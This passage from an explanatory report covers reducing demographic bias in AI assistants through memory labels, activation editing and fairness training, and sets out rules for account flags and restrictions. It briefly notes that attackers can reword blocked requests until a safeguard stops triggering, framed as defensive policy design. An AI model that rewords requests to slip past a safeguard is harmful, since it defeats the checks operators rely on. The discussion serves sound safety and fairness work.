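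Specific labels worked better. A separate model with no memory of the user checked the stored material and attached a note naming any bias it found, such as a tendency to favour young people. This reduced the growth from 2.31 points to 1.05, and from 5.65 to 2.55 with the memory system that had shown the largest effect. But the labelling model has to be capable. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote the labels, the growth rose from 5.65 to 6.25.

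The spread measures only fairness, so it can't show whether labels make an agent ignore memories it should use. The scores were also for job applicants and other strangers, and the labels were meant to flag prejudice about groups. A note that a user is thrifty contains no prejudice, so this kind of labelling would probably miss it.

Instructions can also appear to work in a simple test and then fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with plain prompts. When the researchers added details such as a real company's description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. In these tests the models favoured Black applicants over White ones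 and women over men.

### Editing a model's internal picture of the user

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations. They found the direction that separated one group from another and moved the activations along it to the midpoint between the groups. The differences in interview rates fell to under 2.5% in every case, and usually under 1%. This also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, so the method can handle some proxies that deleting names would miss. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a percent for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

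Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested a similar method on users rather than applicants. They had users hint at their race, gender or age during a chat and then ask for five films. In one set of conversations with Qwen3-8B, removing the direction associated with race reduced the share of films linked to the user's race by about 13 percentage points. Instructing the model to ignore demographics had a smaller effect, and with another model it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Removing such directions lowered general knowledge scores by at most 2.8 points.

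The edits were not very precise. Yan and colleagues tried to remove one trait while leaving another alone in 18 settings. The targeted content fell significantly in seven, and the other trait stayed unchanged in only three of those. They warn that removing age could stop a model from recommending suitable films to a child. They present the method as a way to study causes, not as ready for a product.

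### Training a model to ignore irrelevant traits

Ordinary training can create implicit ranking of users. Reinforcement learning often uses a separate reward model to score answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that its reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. As training proceeded, answers became more helpful overall, but the differences between groups grew.

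To counter this, the researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. Their most successful method adds a penalty when answers written for one group would score better than answers written for the other. For a pair about a woman and a man, the penalty is

½ × (average score of answers for her − average score of answers for him, reworded for her)² + the same term with the two swapped

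Each bracket compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward model that gives higher scores to one prompt regardless of the answer can't distort the result. Comparing scores also lets the two answers differ in wording.

The method kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, and the models judging the answers rated their advice and tone as more even-handed. Bias still grew, but more slowly. When the researchers also trained on prompts where identity matters, the gap on a test of yes-or-no decisions was as large as with ordinary training.

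These findings seem to conflict with those of Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, who found less gender stereotyping after reinforcement learning. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. Demir and colleagues began with a small model they had first trained on conversations with no mention of people, so it had little bias to remove. They also measured differences in quality and tone, not just harmful stereotypes.

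Another version of the training penalised any difference in the model's next-word predictions. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers it inserted needless remarks about the person's identity. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on multiple-choice tests to show that training has worked.

The training covered only race and gender, but earlier audits found the most consistent gaps between users who differed in education or command of English. Training pairs for those traits would be harder to label because less fluent readers sometimes need a simpler explanation.

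### Whether equal treatment erases useful tailoring

A common objection to all these remedies is that an assistant becomes less helpful when it ignores who its users are. Some evidence supports this. The strict similarity score discarded most of the useful memories, and the trained models in Demir and colleagues' study answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer depended on race or gender.

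However, the loss may be smaller than developers expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, and some of the answers used the participants' own memories. Participants did not consistently prefer the answers that used memories, and they liked heavy personalisation less. Automatic graders favoured the personalised answers more often than participants did, so a company that relies on them could overestimate how much personalisation its users want.

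Developers can also avoid much of the loss by requiring equal quality instead of identical answers. Demir and colleagues sorted their pairs into requests where identity should make no difference (such as cooking instructions), requests where it should (such as a list of notable female film-makers), and requests where either approach is reasonable (such as advice before a blind date). They applied the penalty only to the first group. Quality on requests where identity mattered stayed close to its starting level, while under ordinary training it fell. People will dispute how requests are sorted, but if a developer doesn't sort them openly, the sorting will depend on the reward model.

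### Rules for access levels

These remedies are not enough for a security flag, because the company may act on the flag outside the model. For flags and other restrictions, companies need rules that stop a judgement about one kind of risk from becoming a general rating of the user. Companies already follow parts of the rules below, and the last column lists what is only proposed.

| Rule | Current practice | Still a proposal |
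|---|---|---|
| One stated purpose | OpenAI and Anthropic tie many restrictions to cybersecurity or biology | A commitment to use the record for nothing else |
| No effect on other subjects | Claude Fable switches models for the request that triggered the safeguard | An end to OpenAI's extra checks on a flagged account's unrelated requests |
| Notice | OpenAI shows notices for cybersecurity checks, and Anthropic has promised them for downgraded requests | Notice of every lasting restriction |
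| Reasons | OpenAI publishes general criteria for its security programme | The category of concern and the period of activity involved |
| Human appeal | Anthropic accepts appeals against bans | A deadline, and a reviewer who can restore access |
| Expiry | OpenAI's restriction on a business's access lasts seven days | An end date for every flag, with fresh evidence needed to renew it |
| Separate records | OpenAI treats safety uses of context as separate from personalisation settings | Enforcement records that never enter the model's context |

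Separate settings don't guarantee separate records, so a company could keep flags in a database that the answering model can't read. Software would check the subject of each request and look up the flag only if the subject matched the flag's purpose. The programmer who had studied malware might then face an extra check when asking about exploits, but her question about ibuprofen would reach the model without any sign of the flag.

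Separation is not enough by itself. The company could keep the flag out of the context and still send all her requests to a weaker model, so the rule against effects on other subjects also matters. Her old chats about malware might also reach the model through memory, so the memory filter is needed too.

The case for expiry can be put in numbers. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 900 malicious users and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 8% of flagged users were malicious. Suppose the detector runs again some months later, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, and the malicious users are still active. It would miss 90 of them and correctly clear about 9,890 of the innocent users. Among people with no second flag, the share who are malicious is

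90 ÷ (90 + 9,890) ≈ 0.9%

The old flag is now much weaker evidence about the user. A patient attacker could wait for a flag to expire, so a company might reasonably keep flags longer for the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons, than for a suspicious piece of code.

### Whether notice helps abusers

The strongest argument against notifying users of restrictions is that it gives attackers feedback. If a service reports every block immediately, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. After a silent downgrade, the attacker is unsure whether the method or the model failed.

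A company can tell people about a restriction without revealing how it detected them. It could name the general concern, the services affected and the end date, while withholding the phrase or pattern that triggered the detector. It could also delay notices about an account by a day or two, which would make them much less useful to someone testing which wordings avoid detection. In a few cases, such as a police investigation into child abuse, a longer delay would be right.

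Keeping a restriction secret also protects less than it seems to. A determined attacker can discover it by opening a second account and comparing the answers, which few ordinary users would think of doing. Secrecy would mainly hide restrictions from innocent users, who then couldn't appeal against them.
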